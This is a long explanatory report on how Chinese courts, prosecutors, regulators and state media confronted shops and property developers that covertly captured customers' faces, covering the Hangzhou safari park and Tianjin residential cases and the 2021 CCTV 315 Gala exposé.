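# Chinese enforcement against covert commercial facial recognition and its lessons for AI governance

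## How shops capture faces and who in China can stop them

Facial recognition software turns an image of a face into a numerical template and compares that template with others to identify the person. By about 2019 many Chinese businesses used it, including bathroom showrooms, car dealers, property sales offices and amusement parks. Some turned away customers who refused to be scanned. Others practised covert face capture, recording and analysing visitors' faces without their knowledge or consent. Courts, the state broadcaster, regulators and police reacted over the following years. National rules followed, chiefly the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) of 2021 and measures on facial recognition in 2025.

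### From camera to customer file

Shops can capture faces covertly without equipment that a customer might notice. Jeff Shi, a vice-president of the Chinese software company SenseTime, said that a shop's existing security cameras would be enough (Lord, 2019, *Retail Revolution*).

The software first finds a face in the video picture. According to MITRE (2021), an American non-profit research organisation, the system then converts the picture into a template, compares that template with those it already holds and computes a similarity score for each pair. A score above a threshold that the operator has chosen counts as a match.

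When a shopper's face matches nothing in the database, the shop's system can store the new template under a new number, which opens a file on that customer. Shoppers are enrolled just by walking in, whereas travellers have to supply a passport photo before a border gate can recognise them. On the next visit, the score clears the threshold and the system adds the visit to the file. If the branches of a chain share one database, a visit to any branch goes into the same file. The state broadcaster, China Central Television (CCTV), reported that the bathroom brand Kohler could follow customers from store to store in this way, according to KEYT's *China is raising the alarm over corporate surveillance*.

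Guessing a customer's age, sex or mood is a separate function from recognizing them. *How Does Facial Recognition Work?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses the term "facial characterization" for this function, in which software classifies a single face without comparing it with any other. Suppliers sold the two functions together. Shi told Lord that SenseTime could attach up to ten data points to each face, including age, sex, apparent happiness and whether the person was a repeat customer. Only the last of these needs recognition. The China Project's *Tech companies hit hard in this year's 315 Gala* (2021) describes cameras from three other suppliers, Ovopark, Ulucu and Reconova, which gave every customer a number and an estimated age and sex. Shop staff could then add their own tags and comments.

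Shi also said that SenseTime kept only a map of 240 dots tracing the contours of a face and had no access to the photos in its clients' databases. This offers little reassurance, because that map is the template used to recognize the person next time, and nobody can change their face the way they change a leaked password.

The accuracy of facial recognition depends on the picture and has improved over time. Lord notes that in 2017 the Shanghai company Yitu won the face search part of an American government contest by finding one person among a million images 80% of the time. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) puts the best algorithms' accuracy above 99% when the software can detect both eyes, though bad light and old reference pictures still lower it. The accuracy of shop systems from around 2020 was probably between these two figures, but suppliers published too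 little to confirm this.

### Counting, verifying and identifying

A shop can count its customers without capturing their faces. According to Lord, the best tool for physical stores before facial recognition was heat map technology, which tracked the number of customers and their movements.

NIST, the American standards institute, distinguishes two kinds of face matching. One-to-one verification compares a face with one stored record to confirm that a person is who they claim to be, as when someone unlocks a phone. One-to-many identification compares a face with a whole database. A shop that recognizes returning customers is using one-to-many identification, even if it never learns their names, because its system has to search all the stored faces for a match.

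A larger database also produces more false matches. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons. A phone that compares each face only with its owner's will rarely make this mistake, but a sales office that compares each newcomer with 10,000 stored faces will make it for nearly one newcomer in ten (1 − 0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.095). The operator can raise the match threshold to reduce these false positives, but the system will then miss more returning visitors.

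Firms accused of identifying customers have tended to say they were only counting them. Caixin's *Facial Recognition and Faulty Cars Targeted at Annual Consumer Rights Show* (2021) quotes a statement from Kohler that it used its cameras only to count customers and did not save, analyse or transfer the data. In the Associated Press's *China state TV raps Kohler, BMW for using facial recognition* (2021), an employee of the fashion brand Max Mara also said its system measured customer flow, captured no personal information and erased its data every night.

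A shop that says "we only count" may be describing its visitor reports accurately and in good faith, while leaving out how the system produces them. Managers want to know how many different people visited, but a simple door counter counts a shop assistant again each time they walk past. *Face Recognition 2.0*, a product page from the camera maker Dahua, advertises a system that uses faces to filter out staff and people who have entered more than once. To do that, the system has to compare each arrival with stored faces, which is one-to-many identification, even though the manager sees only a total. The same product also recognises VIPs, raises blocklist alarms and searches for people by how often they have come in.

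Max Mara's nightly deletion, if it happened, would have limited the matching to a single day, but it would also mean that the system did capture personal information. Kohler's denial is harder to reconcile with CCTV's findings. Sixth Tone's *Data Security Takes Center Stage at Consumer Rights Gala* reports that the showroom cameras logged whether visitors were returning customers, which a system that saves nothing cannot do. An inspector can settle such a dispute only by examining the database to see how long it keeps templates and which branches can search it.

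### Why businesses wanted the faces

Retailers wanted to track customers in physical shops as they did online. A website can log everything a visitor looks at, Gabriel Bianconi of the consultancy Scalar Research told Lord, while most physical stores had nothing comparable. SenseTime proposed linking a shopper's face to the retailer's online records, so that staff could see the person's whole purchase history and recognise big spenders or known shoplifters at the door. China Daily's *It's all going to be on VIP face value* (2017) had already quoted Ding Xiaogang, the head of a Shenzhen startup, on a camera that matched faces against a store's member database and sent the customer's identity to an app. By 2019 Shi was claiming that in each branch of Chinese retail, from malls to luxury brands, at least two of the top three companies were SenseTime customers. The figure comes from a salesman,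 but it suggests that demand was not limited to a few unusual firms.

Property developers had a narrower motive, which was to check who was owed a commission, and more money depended on each face. A Chinese developer sells new flats from its own sales office and also pays outside agents to bring buyers in. Koetse's *The Rise of Facial Recognition in China’s Real Estate Market* explains that a "natural visitor" comes in response to the developer's own marketing, while a "channel" client comes through an intermediary, who earns a commission. In CGTN's *China's home buyers find their moment of facial recognition reckoning* (2020), a broker says that brokers usually get no commission if the buyer had already visited before engaging them. Some brokers got round this by quietly approaching people who had already visited and offering them a discount to register as new clients. A camera at the door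 lets the developer detect this by showing whether a buyer had come before and with whom.

This practice can cost a buyer hundreds of thousands of yuan. *Property sales offices in Nanjing ordered to remove facial recognition systems* (Du, 2020) gives sample figures from a Nanjing agent surnamed Li. An 89-square-metre flat at 27,000 yuan per square metre lists at about 2.4 million yuan. A buyer who bargains directly with the developer might get 10% off and pay 2.16 million, while one who comes through an agent might get 20% off and pay 1.92 million, or 30% off and pay 1.68 million.

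Suppose a buyer visits alone, is offered a 10% discount and goes home to think, after a camera has recorded their face. An agent then offers 20%, and the two return together. The system finds the earlier visit, and the developer treats the buyer as a "client in dispute". Feng confirms in *Increasing use of facial recognition technology in China faces backlash* that the agent's discount is void in such cases. The buyer has lost 240,000 yuan by first visiting without the agent, or 480,000 if the agent could have got 30%. These are one agent's round numbers, but the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily found similar losses, up to 300,000 yuan, in the investigation that Koetse summarises.

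An employee of the developer Sino-Ocean told CGTN that the systems were for handling conflicts between developers and brokers and did not target consumers. Miao Yi, a salesperson in Shanghai, said much the same in Sixth Tone's *Real Estate Firms Secretly Collecting Client Data Via Facial Recognition*, adding that the office kept face images permanently and ordinary video for six months. But the law professor He Yuan told CGTN that sales offices already registered buyers under their real names and had never shown that face capture was the least intrusive way to settle commissions. Li Yi, a lawyer in Nanjing, told Du that a buyer who turns to an agent for a better price does nothing illegal, and that the loophole was the developer's own management problem.

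He Yuan's objection seems stronger, but it leaves out why developers preferred cameras to a visitors' book. Cameras also record visitors who don't give their names. They work best on people who don't know about them, since a buyer who did could cover up or bring an agent on the first visit. The China Project's *Viral video of man evading facial recognition leads to surveillance bans* (2020) describes a man who toured a sales office in Jinan in 2020 wearing a motorcycle helmet to hide his face from the cameras. Putting up a notice would therefore defeat much of the purpose of a developer's system, whereas a clothes shop that did so would lose some data.

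### The companies that supply the systems

Most shops buy their face-capture systems as a package of cameras and a subscription to cloud software that analyses the video. A handful of suppliers sell the same package to thousands of chains.

Ovopark is a Suzhou company known in China as Wandianzhang. CHINASHOP's *Op Retail Technology Co.,Ltd*, a trade fair profile, credits it with 3,000 brands and 300,000 stores, from pharmacies and supermarkets to clothing and cars. Ulucu, a Shanghai company founded in 2009, sells face recognition and re-identification ("ReID"), which follows a person from camera to camera. In a press release from about 2022, Ulucu said it reached more than 3,000 companies, 1.6 million stores and 2 million cameras, and described linking its platform to its clients' membership and checkout systems. Both companies' figures are self-reported and cover every service they sell,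 including remote shop inspections, so they are an upper limit on face capture, not an estimate of it. Ming Yuanyun supplied facial recognition software to more than 6,000 real estate agencies, according to its chief executive in CGTN.

This business model concentrates the data with suppliers. In *Consumer gala exposes privacy violators*, Wang (2021) reports that Ovopark admitted to holding "hundreds of millions of face data". Enforcement against a supplier can affect every chain it serves, rather than just the few cameras in one showroom. Suppliers and customers can also have financial ties. The developer Greenland, whose Ningbo subsidiary the local market regulator later fined for capturing visitors' faces, is one of Reconova's backers (China Daily, 2025).

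### Who can act

No single Chinese agency owns the problem. Six kinds of institution matter most:

- Courts hear civil claims from customers, who can sue for infringement of their rights or for breach of contract. The Supreme People's Court also issues interpretations that bind lower courts, including one on facial recognition in 2021.
- Prosecutors bring criminal charges, and they can also sue on behalf of the public. In March 2021 prosecutors in Jiangmen used that second power against housing compounds that had collected residents' faces, as Sixth Tone reported.
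- The market regulator, meaning the State Administration for Market Regulation and its local bureaus, enforces consumer law and can fine a business without going to court.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the national internet and data regulator, with provincial and local offices.
- The police investigate the illegal collection or sale of personal data when it amounts to a crime, and they also enforce network security rules.
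- CCTV has no legal powers at all. Its yearly consumer rights programme, the 315 Gala, on air since 1991, sends reporters undercover and names companies in prime time, and regulators often open cases within days.

Local departments can also step in. Du reported that the first order to remove cameras from sales offices came from Nanjing in November 2020, where the city's real estate administration had begun inspecting them.

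### The law before 2021

By December 2020, China's general laws already covered a shop that filmed faces in secret. The China Project wrote that month that China had no nationwide law on the use of biometric data, which was true only of laws written specifically for biometrics.

The oldest of these laws is the Consumer Rights Protection Law. Under Article 29, a business that collects personal information must have a lawful and necessary reason, state the purpose, method and scope, and get the consumer's agreement. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, puts similar duties on anyone who runs a network, and its definition of personal information includes biometric data. The Civil Code, which took effect on 1 January 2021, made the protection of personal information part of every person's civil rights. It requires consent and disclosure of the rules for handling data, and it lets people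 demand deletion when a business breaks the law or its own promises.

None of the three spelled out what consent to a face scan should look like. Under a national standard from October 2020, a business should tell people separately about biometric collection and get their explicit agreement. The standard was not binding, but in *头盔哥来了,开发商咋办*, a note for developers from the law firm Guantao, 郑 and 梁 thought regulators and courts would probably consult it. They advised that capturing visitors' faces without consent already carried legal risk.

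Developers had gone ahead anyway. Li Yi, the Nanjing lawyer, blamed this mainly on a lack of supervision. Li told Du that suing took too much time and money, so home buyers might do better to wear masks and sunglasses until the cameras came down.

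## What the court cases decided

One plaintiff, Guo Bing, was an associate professor of law in Hangzhou. In April 2019 he paid 1,360 yuan for annual passes to Hangzhou Safari Park for himself and his wife. The couple gave the park their ID numbers, fingerprints and photographs and agreed to enter by fingerprint (Ma, 2021, *Court upholds ruling in facial recognition case*). That October the park shut its fingerprint gates and texted passholders that they could not enter normally until they had registered their faces.

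Guo first hoped that prosecutors would take the case. In an interview for Sixth Tone's *A Professor, a Zoo, and the Future of Facial Recognition in China*, he recalled forwarding the text message he received on 17 October to a friend in a prosecutor's office. The friend said a public interest suit would need a very solid legal basis, and no such suit followed. Guo then went to the park, where he found staff using their phones to scan visitors' faces. On 28 October he filed his own suit at the Fuyang District People's Court, the first in China over facial recognition.

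On 20 November 2020 the court ordered the park to delete Guo's facial data, including the photograph taken for his pass, and to pay him 1,038 yuan. This was made up of 678 yuan for the lost value of the contract, about half the price of passes that had about half a year left, and 360 yuan for his travel. Both sides appealed. On 9 April 2021 the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the award and ordered the park to delete Guo's fingerprint data as well.

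The case took 529 days from filing to final ruling, including 389 before the first judgment. The award was just under two yuan per day of litigation. Guo then asked the Zhejiang High People's Court for a retrial, which it refused.

### Why Guo won only for himself

Both courts treated the case as a contract dispute. Guo had bought a pass that used fingerprint entry, and the park changed the entry method partway through the year without his agreement. China Justice Observer's *China's First Case Over Facial Recognition Ruled in Hangzhou* (2020) reports that the Fuyang court held that this change breached the contract.

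The park's collection of Guo's data had to be "lawful, justified and necessary" as well as agreed to. According to China Justice Observer's *China's First Facial Recognition Case* (2021), the Fuyang court accepted that collecting fingerprints and faces to speed up entry could meet that standard. It also found that Guo had agreed to give his fingerprints, because the park had told him before he paid that it would collect them. But the park didn't need facial data for a pass that opened the gate by fingerprint, so the court ordered it to delete his photograph.

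The appeal court objected to the photograph on different grounds, because the park had taken it without saying that it was for facial recognition. The park replied that it had never turned the photographs into face templates. The court answered that the park had intended to, and that doing so would have exceeded the purpose for which it took them. The court also required the park to delete the fingerprints, because the fingerprint gates had shut and the park no longer had a use for them. Even valid consent therefore did not entitle a business to keep biometric data once the reason for collecting it had lapsed.

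Guo also accused the park of fraud, but neither court upheld the claim. Both found that a prominent notice on the premises told buyers what information they would have to give, so it was hard to argue that the park had deceived them. The photograph came closer to deception, because the park had not disclosed what it was for. The appeal court treated this as a breach of data protection principles and ordered the park to delete the photograph.

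Guo mainly wanted the courts to strike down the notice and text messages that made face scans compulsory, which would have helped every passholder. *“人脸识别第一案”判决的法理分析* (Lao Dongyan, 2022), a Tsinghua University law professor's critique of both judgments, explains why the courts refused. Guo had never accepted the new terms, so the notice about faces never became part of his contract, and he therefore had no direct legal interest in whether it was valid.

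This reasoning makes the rule hard for any customer to challenge, because a passholder who refuses the scan has no standing and the courts treat one who submits to it as having agreed. Lao argues that the judgments also in effect confirmed that the notice was valid for other passholders.

### What the courts left open

The courts never decided whether the park could keep turning away people who refused to have their faces scanned (Shen, 2021, *China’s first facial-recognition lawsuit comes to an end with new ruling*). After the first judgment, Xinmin Evening News (2020), in *看动物刷人脸？“第一案”判了！*, wrote that the ruling solved only Guo's own problem. Some state media told readers they could now "bravely say no to facial recognition" (quoted in Shen, 2021), although anyone who refused at the safari park would have had no ruling to rely on.

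Guo blamed the gap on the court's finding that there was no consent to face entry. He told Sixth Tone that he and the park had both accepted that there was. If the court had found consent, it would then have had to consider whether scanning faces was legitimate and necessary. Instead, it could decide the case on breach of contract alone. Guo suspected that the judges wanted to avoid a ruling that would affect many other businesses.

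After the appeal, it was unclear whether the park still required face scans for annual passes. When a Sixth Tone reporter posed as a customer that April, an employee first said a scan was required, then agreed to register the reporter without one when asked. Customers who did not know to ask would presumably have been scanned.

Lao thinks the courts could have gone further under existing law. They held that Guo still had freedom of choice because he could have bought day tickets instead. At 220 yuan each, day tickets for two adults would have cost more than their passes by the fourth visit. The courts also accepted that facial recognition was necessary because it was faster and more accurate, although staff could have checked an identity card against the pass. By that reasoning, almost any face scanner would count as necessary, since nearly all of them save time.

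Lao also raises two objections about proof. The courts refused to order that a third party witness the deletion, as Guo had asked, so he had to take the park's word for it. They also expected him to show that the park had stored or used his data badly, even though a customer cannot inspect a company's servers and the Cybersecurity Law already required the company to keep data safe.

The judges took some care. Lao acknowledges that the Fuyang court put the case before its judicial committee, a panel of senior judges, and consulted experts on the right to deletion. The judges also had no law written for facial recognition to apply, and a draft of the PIPL appeared only a month before the first judgment. That was a fair reason to be cautious about banning face-only entry everywhere, but a weaker excuse for reading necessity loosely, because the Cybersecurity Law already required necessity separately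 from consent.

### Residents against face-only gates

In 2020, Lao protested against a face-scanning entry system at her own housing compound, Sixth Tone reports. Lee and Zhou's *FRT Regulation in China* lists residential security among the common private uses of the technology. Compulsory scanning burdens residents more than zoo visitors, who can choose to go somewhere else.

One of these disputes reached the Tianjin No. 1 Intermediate People's Court. A resident surnamed Gu lived in a large complex whose property manager had used facial recognition at the entrance since February 2020. Gu had let the manager record his face when he moved in. He later objected several times that the face scan was the only way in, and then sued to have the manager delete his data, give him another means of entry and pay his lawyer.

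The Heping District People's Court dismissed all of Gu's claims. It held that he had produced no evidence that anyone had leaked, altered or lost his data, the same demand for proof of mishandling that Lao had criticised in Guo's case. The manager said it kept the data on an internal database with no network connection. The court also accepted that the building needed face scans for epidemic control.

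Gu appealed, arguing that he had never alleged a leak and that the lower court had confused the protection of personal information with privacy. The Tianjin appeal judgment (2022), dated 18 May, held that the case concerned personal information and overturned the first ruling. This meant Gu no longer had to show that his data had come to harm. It was enough that the manager was still using facial recognition as Gu's only way to enter after he had objected.

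The appeal court held that the manager had acted lawfully in introducing face entry, with residents' agreement, in a crowded complex that was hard to secure. But Gu won under Article 10 of the 2021 court interpretation, which lets residents who do not accept face-only entry demand another reasonable method. The manager argued that the owners' committee had approved the scanners, but the court held that this did not answer an individual's objection. The manager also produced no evidence that epidemic rules required the scanners. Gu's original consent did not count against him, because he had in effect withdrawn it by complaining.

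The court gave the manager five days to delete Gu's facial data, offer him another way in and pay him 6,200 yuan, the full cost of his lawyer. Gu got the alternative that Guo had wanted. The appeal took only 100 days from when the court accepted the case. The main difference from Guo's case was that by 2022 a written rule covered Gu's situation. The relevant article applies only to people entering the buildings where they live or work, so a visitor to a zoo or a showroom could not have used it.

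Gu won, but the scanners stayed in place for everyone who had not objected. The order also did not include the written proof of deletion he had asked for, so he was no better able than Guo to check that his data was gone.

### Suits brought by prosecutors

Prosecutors can avoid some of these limits by bringing public interest suits, which do not require an injured customer to come forward and allow a remedy for everyone in a database. Jiangmen prosecutors took this approach against housing compounds in March 2021, arguing that the compounds had broken the law by not telling residents how their facial data would be stored and used.

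CCTV's 315 Gala report on shop cameras aired the same month, and Guo told Sixth Tone that prosecutors in many places acted quickly after it. One inquiry announced at that time was into the camera supplier Ovopark, and its outcome remains unclear. A ruling would have helped show whether the law applied to suppliers as well as shops. Ovopark does not appear in the six model cases on personal information that China's top prosecutors' office published in January 2026.

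One of those six cases concerns commercial facial recognition. According to CCTV News (2026), in *聚焦停车扫码、人脸识别*, prosecutors in Chongqing's Liangjiang New Area examined property managers and developers. They had individual firms correct their practices, then pressed for changes across the industry, using the 2025 Measures as their standard. The other five cases concern parking apps, fake job advertisements, the publication of private details online, the sale of data about the dead and their families, and ticket touts.

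Cases of this kind often end without a trial. CCTV News describes only one of the six, a case from Hangzhou's Lin'an district about publishing private details, as a civil suit that prosecutors filed to hold someone liable. In Jingdezhen, prosecutors dealt with the ticket touts by sending a formal recommendation to the responsible regulator. This is quicker than going to court, but it produces no judgment that a later plaintiff could cite.

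A Shanghai case more closely resembles that of a shopper who never agreed to a scan. In 2025 a volunteer tipped off prosecutors in Jiading district about a local half marathon. Two photo-sharing apps working with the organisers held more than 600,000 pictures, which runners could search by face to find their own. The prosecutors' newspaper 检察日报 (2026) reports that the platform removed the pictures on 1 March 2026 under the prosecutors' supervision. Organisers must now get runners' explicit agreement before using their facial data.

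The prosecutors reasoned that runners who agree to be photographed have not agreed to facial recognition, which needs separate consent. By the same reasoning, a shop's sign announcing security cameras would not cover software that turns the footage into facial templates. This argument is more useful to shoppers than anything the Hangzhou courts said, but no judge has endorsed it in the marathon case, and the account comes from the prosecutors' own paper.

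### The Supreme People's Court's cases of June 2025

In June 2025 the Supreme People's Court published two sets of model cases, which it uses to show lower courts how to decide similar disputes. The first set, released on 12 June, included a criminal case about facial data. Cao (2025), in *Top court urges severe punishment for collecting, selling people's private data*, reports that a man surnamed Xu began buying facial images of about 130 people in June 2021, along with software to bypass face checks. Xu used them to unlock game accounts without the owners' consent, rented out the software and resold the data, making 6,000 yuan. A second man, Li, used the software to unlock social media accounts and made 30,000 yuan from reselling facial photos and videos. Xu went to prison for nine months and Li for six.

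That set also included the case of a man surnamed Han, who was sentenced to three years and one month for taking control of 193 home security cameras. The remaining cases were civil and concerned the misuse of people's identities online. China Justice Observer's *SPC Releases Typical Cases on AI Voice, Face-Swapping & Cyberbullying* (2025) lists one involving a dubbing company that copied a person's voice with AI and another involving a software firm that built a face-swapping app around someone's portrait.

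None of these cases involved a business watching its own customers. Xu and Li traded in other people's faces and used them to defeat security checks, and those acts set them apart. Scale does not explain the difference in treatment, since Xu had the faces of about 130 people and Ovopark had admitted to holding hundreds of millions. The offence is broader than resale and break-ins. Bird & Bird's *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2025) summarises it as illegally obtaining, selling or providing personal information in serious circumstances. A shop that secretly captures faces arguably "obtains" them illegally, but the June cases did not test that reading.

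The second set, dated 16 June, dealt with online shopping and services. The Supreme People's Court's *SPC releases typical civil cases involving online consumption* (2025) lists excessive collection of consumer data among its subjects. The case on that subject involved a dictionary app that collected users' phone numbers, pre-ticked the consent box and shut down if users refused its privacy policy. Bird & Bird reports that the court found against the developer because looking up a word does not require a phone number.

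This dictionary case may be the most relevant of the eleven to shops, although it did not involve faces. The Hangzhou courts had asked whether biometrics made entry more efficient, whereas these judges asked what the service needed in order to work. Covert face capture would almost certainly fail the second test, because a showroom can sell a bath without knowing whether the buyer has visited before. A property developer could reply that settling commissions is a real business need, but it would then have to explain why a home buyer's purchase depends on it.

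### Why customers so rarely sue

Guo and Gu both knew about the facial recognition because it controlled a door they needed to go through. Showroom customers whose faces are captured covertly have no reason to suspect that a record of them exists, so they have no reason to see a lawyer, even when the breach is clear. In People's Daily's *人脸信息安全保护有了新办法* (2025), the Tsinghua law professor Cheng Xiao says that a home-improvement company that tracked customers this way plainly broke the rule that it must inform people and get their consent.

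Customers who do find out have little to gain from suing. In a note from August 2021, the law firm 汉坤 (2021) observed that individuals struggle to gather and preserve electronic evidence and can claim only for damage they can prove. The firm thought private suits unlikely because costs are high and awards are low. Guo made the same complaint to Sixth Tone, adding that China does not allow American-style class actions, in which many people with small claims share the cost of one case.

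Lao argues that the Hangzhou judgments also give businesses little financial reason to stop using facial recognition, because few customers sue, and those who win get only a little money and the deletion of their data. The Tianjin award helped plaintiffs more by covering Gu's legal fees, though it paid him nothing for his trouble. An award that small would be unlikely to deter a property developer. In the Nanjing agent's example, a single face match that voided a buyer's extra discount was worth 240,000 yuan, nearly 39 times what Gu's property manager had to pay him.

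Home buyers may have a stronger claim than these awards suggest. Article 1182 of the Civil Code, which the Tianjin court applied, lets courts measure damages by the victim's loss or the wrongdoer's gain. A buyer who lost a discount because of a hidden camera could in principle sue for the full amount. The buyer would have to prove that the camera caused the loss, and might first have to persuade the judge that they were entitled to the discount. Neither Guo nor Gu made such a claim.

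National figures do not show how many people have sued over facial recognition. China Daily's *Top court releases landmark data-related cases to guide adjudication* (2025) reports that courts concluded twice as many data-related cases in 2024 as in 2021, but that count includes data disputes of every kind. When the 2021 court interpretation came out, Guodong Du, a commentator at China Justice Observer, wrote that it remained to be seen whether many people would sue and whether their suits would curb the abuse. The model cases the top court selected in June 2025 included no suit by a shopper over covert face capture. This is weak evidence that few shoppers sue, because courts choose model cases for their lessons rather than as a representative sample, though few suits are what one would expect given the incentives. *Personal data breach made criminal offense* (Cao, 2025) quotes a lawyer, Wei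 Jingfeng, who suggested that prosecutors consider public interest suits when someone illegally collects personal information on a large scale.

The number of suits and the size of awards may undervalue a case like Guo's. In China Justice Observer's view, he sued partly to start a public debate and succeeded. He also sent lawmakers a proposal for stricter protection of biometric data while they were consulting on the draft PIPL. Within four months of the final ruling in his case, residents had a right to refuse face-only entry, and Gu relied on that right to win the following year.

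It is hard to say how much of this Guo caused. The draft PIPL was public before his first judgment, and the 315 Gala had brought shop cameras to national attention before his last. The judgments probably contributed less than the publicity around them. Lao finds that the judgments clearly conflict with the 2021 rules on disclosure, deletion and data security, which suggests that the rule-makers read the law's purpose more generously than the Hangzhou judges.

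## What journalists uncovered and how companies responded

In mid-November 2020, a few days before Guo won his first judgment, the eight-second video of the home buyer wearing a motorcycle helmet in Jinan spread across Chinese social media. TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, reported that the scene was staged, though The China Project and several other outlets treated it as genuine. An estate agent had shared the clip, and agents had a motive to embarrass developers, whose cameras cost them commissions, but this doesn't prove that an agent staged it.

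Around 22 November, the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily published an investigation of sales offices that were using facial recognition cameras. Xing (2021), in *Facial Recognition*, translates the headline as a promise to reveal how the offices used the technology to the disadvantage of existing customers. According to CGTN, the newspaper found hardly any notices telling visitors about the systems. Koetse notes that some blogs had already warned about the practice in 2019.

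Developers said they used the cameras only to settle commission disputes. But in an interview quoted by CGTN, Zeng Weixiong, chief executive of the supplier Ming Yuanyun, had said that sales offices could link a face to the buyer's other personal data and build a profile. The developer could then tailor its offer to the number of bedrooms the buyer wanted or whether they had children. Zeng was promoting a product and may have exaggerated what clients did with it, but a developer doesn't need information about a buyer's children to find out who introduced the buyer.

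### Nanjing orders the cameras out

Nanjing's real estate administration began inspecting sales offices on Friday 27 November. According to Du, developers in three parts of the city received notices that weekend to remove their facial recognition systems. This happened about a week after the newspaper investigation, whereas Guo had waited more than a year for a first judgment, which bound only one park.

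The order had less effect at first than the headlines implied. On Monday 30 November, several sales offices told Du that their systems were still running. Reports also disagreed about what the city had banned. CGTN wrote that the notice banned facial recognition software in sales offices. *Information collection, use to get tightened oversight* (Zhang, 2020) described notices in Nanjing and nearby Xuzhou that barred offices from photographing visitors without consent. Under that version, a developer could have kept its cameras and added a consent form. The South China Morning Post asked the city's housing bureau to confirm the order, but the bureau did not immediately respond (*Chinese cities target facial recognition to curb abuse of personal data*).

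He Yanzhe, an expert at the China Electronics Standardization Institute, told CCTV that the sales offices were clearly breaking the law and that officials should deal with them immediately. He said that making them uninstall every camera would not be enough, because businesses needed official guidance on where and how they could use cameras properly.

### What the public feared

A 2019 survey helps to explain why a staged video had such an effect. Most of the more than 6,000 people surveyed in China agreed that facial recognition was convenient and good for public safety, but 80% worried that poor security would leak their personal information. Sixth Tone, which reports these figures, does not say who ran the survey or how they chose the respondents, so the 80% is not a reliable estimate for the whole population. The survey still suggests that people can like the technology while distrusting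 those who operate it.

The Supreme People's Court has cited another poll, in which about a third of respondents reported losses or privacy violations. Respondents could report only what they knew about, so a shopper whose face a showroom had covertly recorded would have answered no. Someone who had lost money to fraud might have blamed a leaked face without being able to tell where the fraudster got the data. The poll is therefore better evidence of how many people felt harmed than of how many shops captured faces.

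Secrecy seems to have angered people more than face scanning itself. Kong Yiying, an advertising worker in Guangdong, told China Daily after the 2021 broadcast that scanning people's faces without their knowledge was "like theft". Kong also thought paying online by face was much safer than any other method.

### What CCTV filmed

The first of nine segments in CCTV's 315 Gala on 15 March 2021 was about face capture. It reported that more than 20 brands had facial recognition systems in their stores, according to TechNode's *Tech in the crosshairs on CCTV consumer rights day* (2021). Reporters visited shops undercover and got managers at the camera suppliers to talk about their products.

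*City shops using face recognition cameras*, from the Shanghai news site SHINE, describes how a CCTV reporter tested the system at a Kohler outlet. After his visit, he found that it had captured his face three times in two minutes and given all three captures the same code. The system had recognised the three pictures as one person, which a simple door counter cannot do. This is stronger evidence than anything a salesman said, because the reporter knew who had been in the shop and could check the result.

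A Kohler employee said the cameras helped any outlet prepare to receive a customer who had already visited another branch, and to quote them a price.

CCTV's evidence on how many Kohler stores had the cameras was weaker. Its reporters saw them at three outlets in Shanghai. The claim that every Kohler outlet in China had them came from a manager surnamed Chen at the supplier Ovopark, who had an interest in making the business sound large. News reports then put the number in the "hundreds" (KEYT) or the "thousands" (Sixth Tone). The Kohler employee confirmed that other outlets also had cameras, but CCTV did not establish how many.

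The count of 20 or more brands also does not show how common face capture was in Chinese retail. Reporters looking for an exposé choose shops where they expect to find face capture, and the coverage does not include the number of shops they checked where they found none.

The other shops CCTV named were a Max Mara store in Shanghai's Grand Gateway 66 mall, which used Ovopark's cameras, and a BMW dealer supplied by Ulucu. SHINE places the dealer in Shenzhen, but KEYT places it in the Shanghai area. Chinascope's summary of CCTV's report lists four suppliers: Ovopark, Ulucu, Reconova and the Guangzhou company Yaliang.

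The most troubling feature in the broadcast was described by a Yaliang manager, who said shops could tag "special groups" such as competitors, whistleblowers and reporters, blacklist them and find out whenever one of them came in. A shop that did this could hide its conduct from the people most likely to expose it. CCTV's evidence that the feature existed was the manager's account, and the reports do not describe a shop using it.

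### How large the databases were

Ovopark claimed to have installed millions of cameras. SHINE puts the company's collection at "more than 100 million pieces of face data", while Wang and Chinascope put it at "hundreds of millions". These may be different translations of the same imprecise remark.

Even the smaller number, 100 million, could represent far fewer people if each capture counts as a piece of data. The CCTV reporter generated three captures in two minutes, and a regular customer would generate many more.

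The claim about cameras suggests otherwise, however. If Ovopark had two million cameras and 200 million records, it had an average of 100 records per camera. At the rate in CCTV's test, one visitor would generate 100 captures in 67 minutes, and a camera in a busy shop would exceed that total within a day. So either the records were files on individual shoppers, or most of the cameras did not capture faces, or Ovopark deleted most of what it collected. Files on individuals would be the most worrying explanation, though one person could have a separate file with each chain they visited.

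Chen also said the software recognised 95% of people without face masks and 80% to 85% of those with them. The figures are plausible for the time, but they don't include how often the system mistook one customer for another. They suggest that a mask, which most shoppers carried in March 2021, gave little protection against recognition.

### What the companies said in their defence

Kohler apologised to customers but insisted that it had only counted them, without saving or analysing any data. Its own employee had undercut this claim by saying on film that the cameras help the company to target its sales efforts, according to Reuters' *Kohler, Ford, Infiniti in spotlight on China consumer rights show*.

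Ovopark's defence did not help Kohler either. According to Global Times' *Tech supplier to Chinese unit of Kohler conducts internal investigation* (2021), Ovopark said that its clients used the biometric data only to analyse their customers and that the data would not leak. But Kohler was denying that it had analysed anyone. Kohler may have bought the full system and used only the visitor count, but then its staff would have had no reason to talk about preparing quotes for returning customers.

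BMW did not dispute what CCTV had shown. It told the Associated Press that the dealers were Chinese-owned, that it did not control them and that it constantly advised them to follow the law. This may well be accurate, but a customer in a BMW showroom has little reason to know who owns it. The dealer's operator, Zhengtong Auto, said it had removed its cameras.

Max Mara, like Kohler, said it was only counting visitors, and Chinese state media reported that the company had suspended its cameras. Heytea, a popular Chinese tea chain, had also installed cameras with facial recognition but denied collecting biometric information from customers. An outsider cannot test that denial, because a camera looks the same whether facial recognition is on or off.

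### The first three days

The broadcast aired on the evening of Monday 15 March. Some of the companies accused in other segments, including three job sites and the carmaker Infiniti, apologised within hours. Kohler posted its own apology on Tuesday and said it had told stores to remove the cameras overnight and switch off any they could not dismantle in time. The same day, Ovopark set up a working group to investigate the company and promised to report its progress.

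On Wednesday prosecutors announced their inquiry into Ovopark. That week, regulators in Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen also said they would investigate companies accused of misusing facial data. CCTV had found the shops and the other suppliers in these cities, so officials seem to have started with the companies the programme named. Later enforcement went beyond those companies. Feng found that several cities tightened their enforcement after the gala, and Ningbo fined three property developers.

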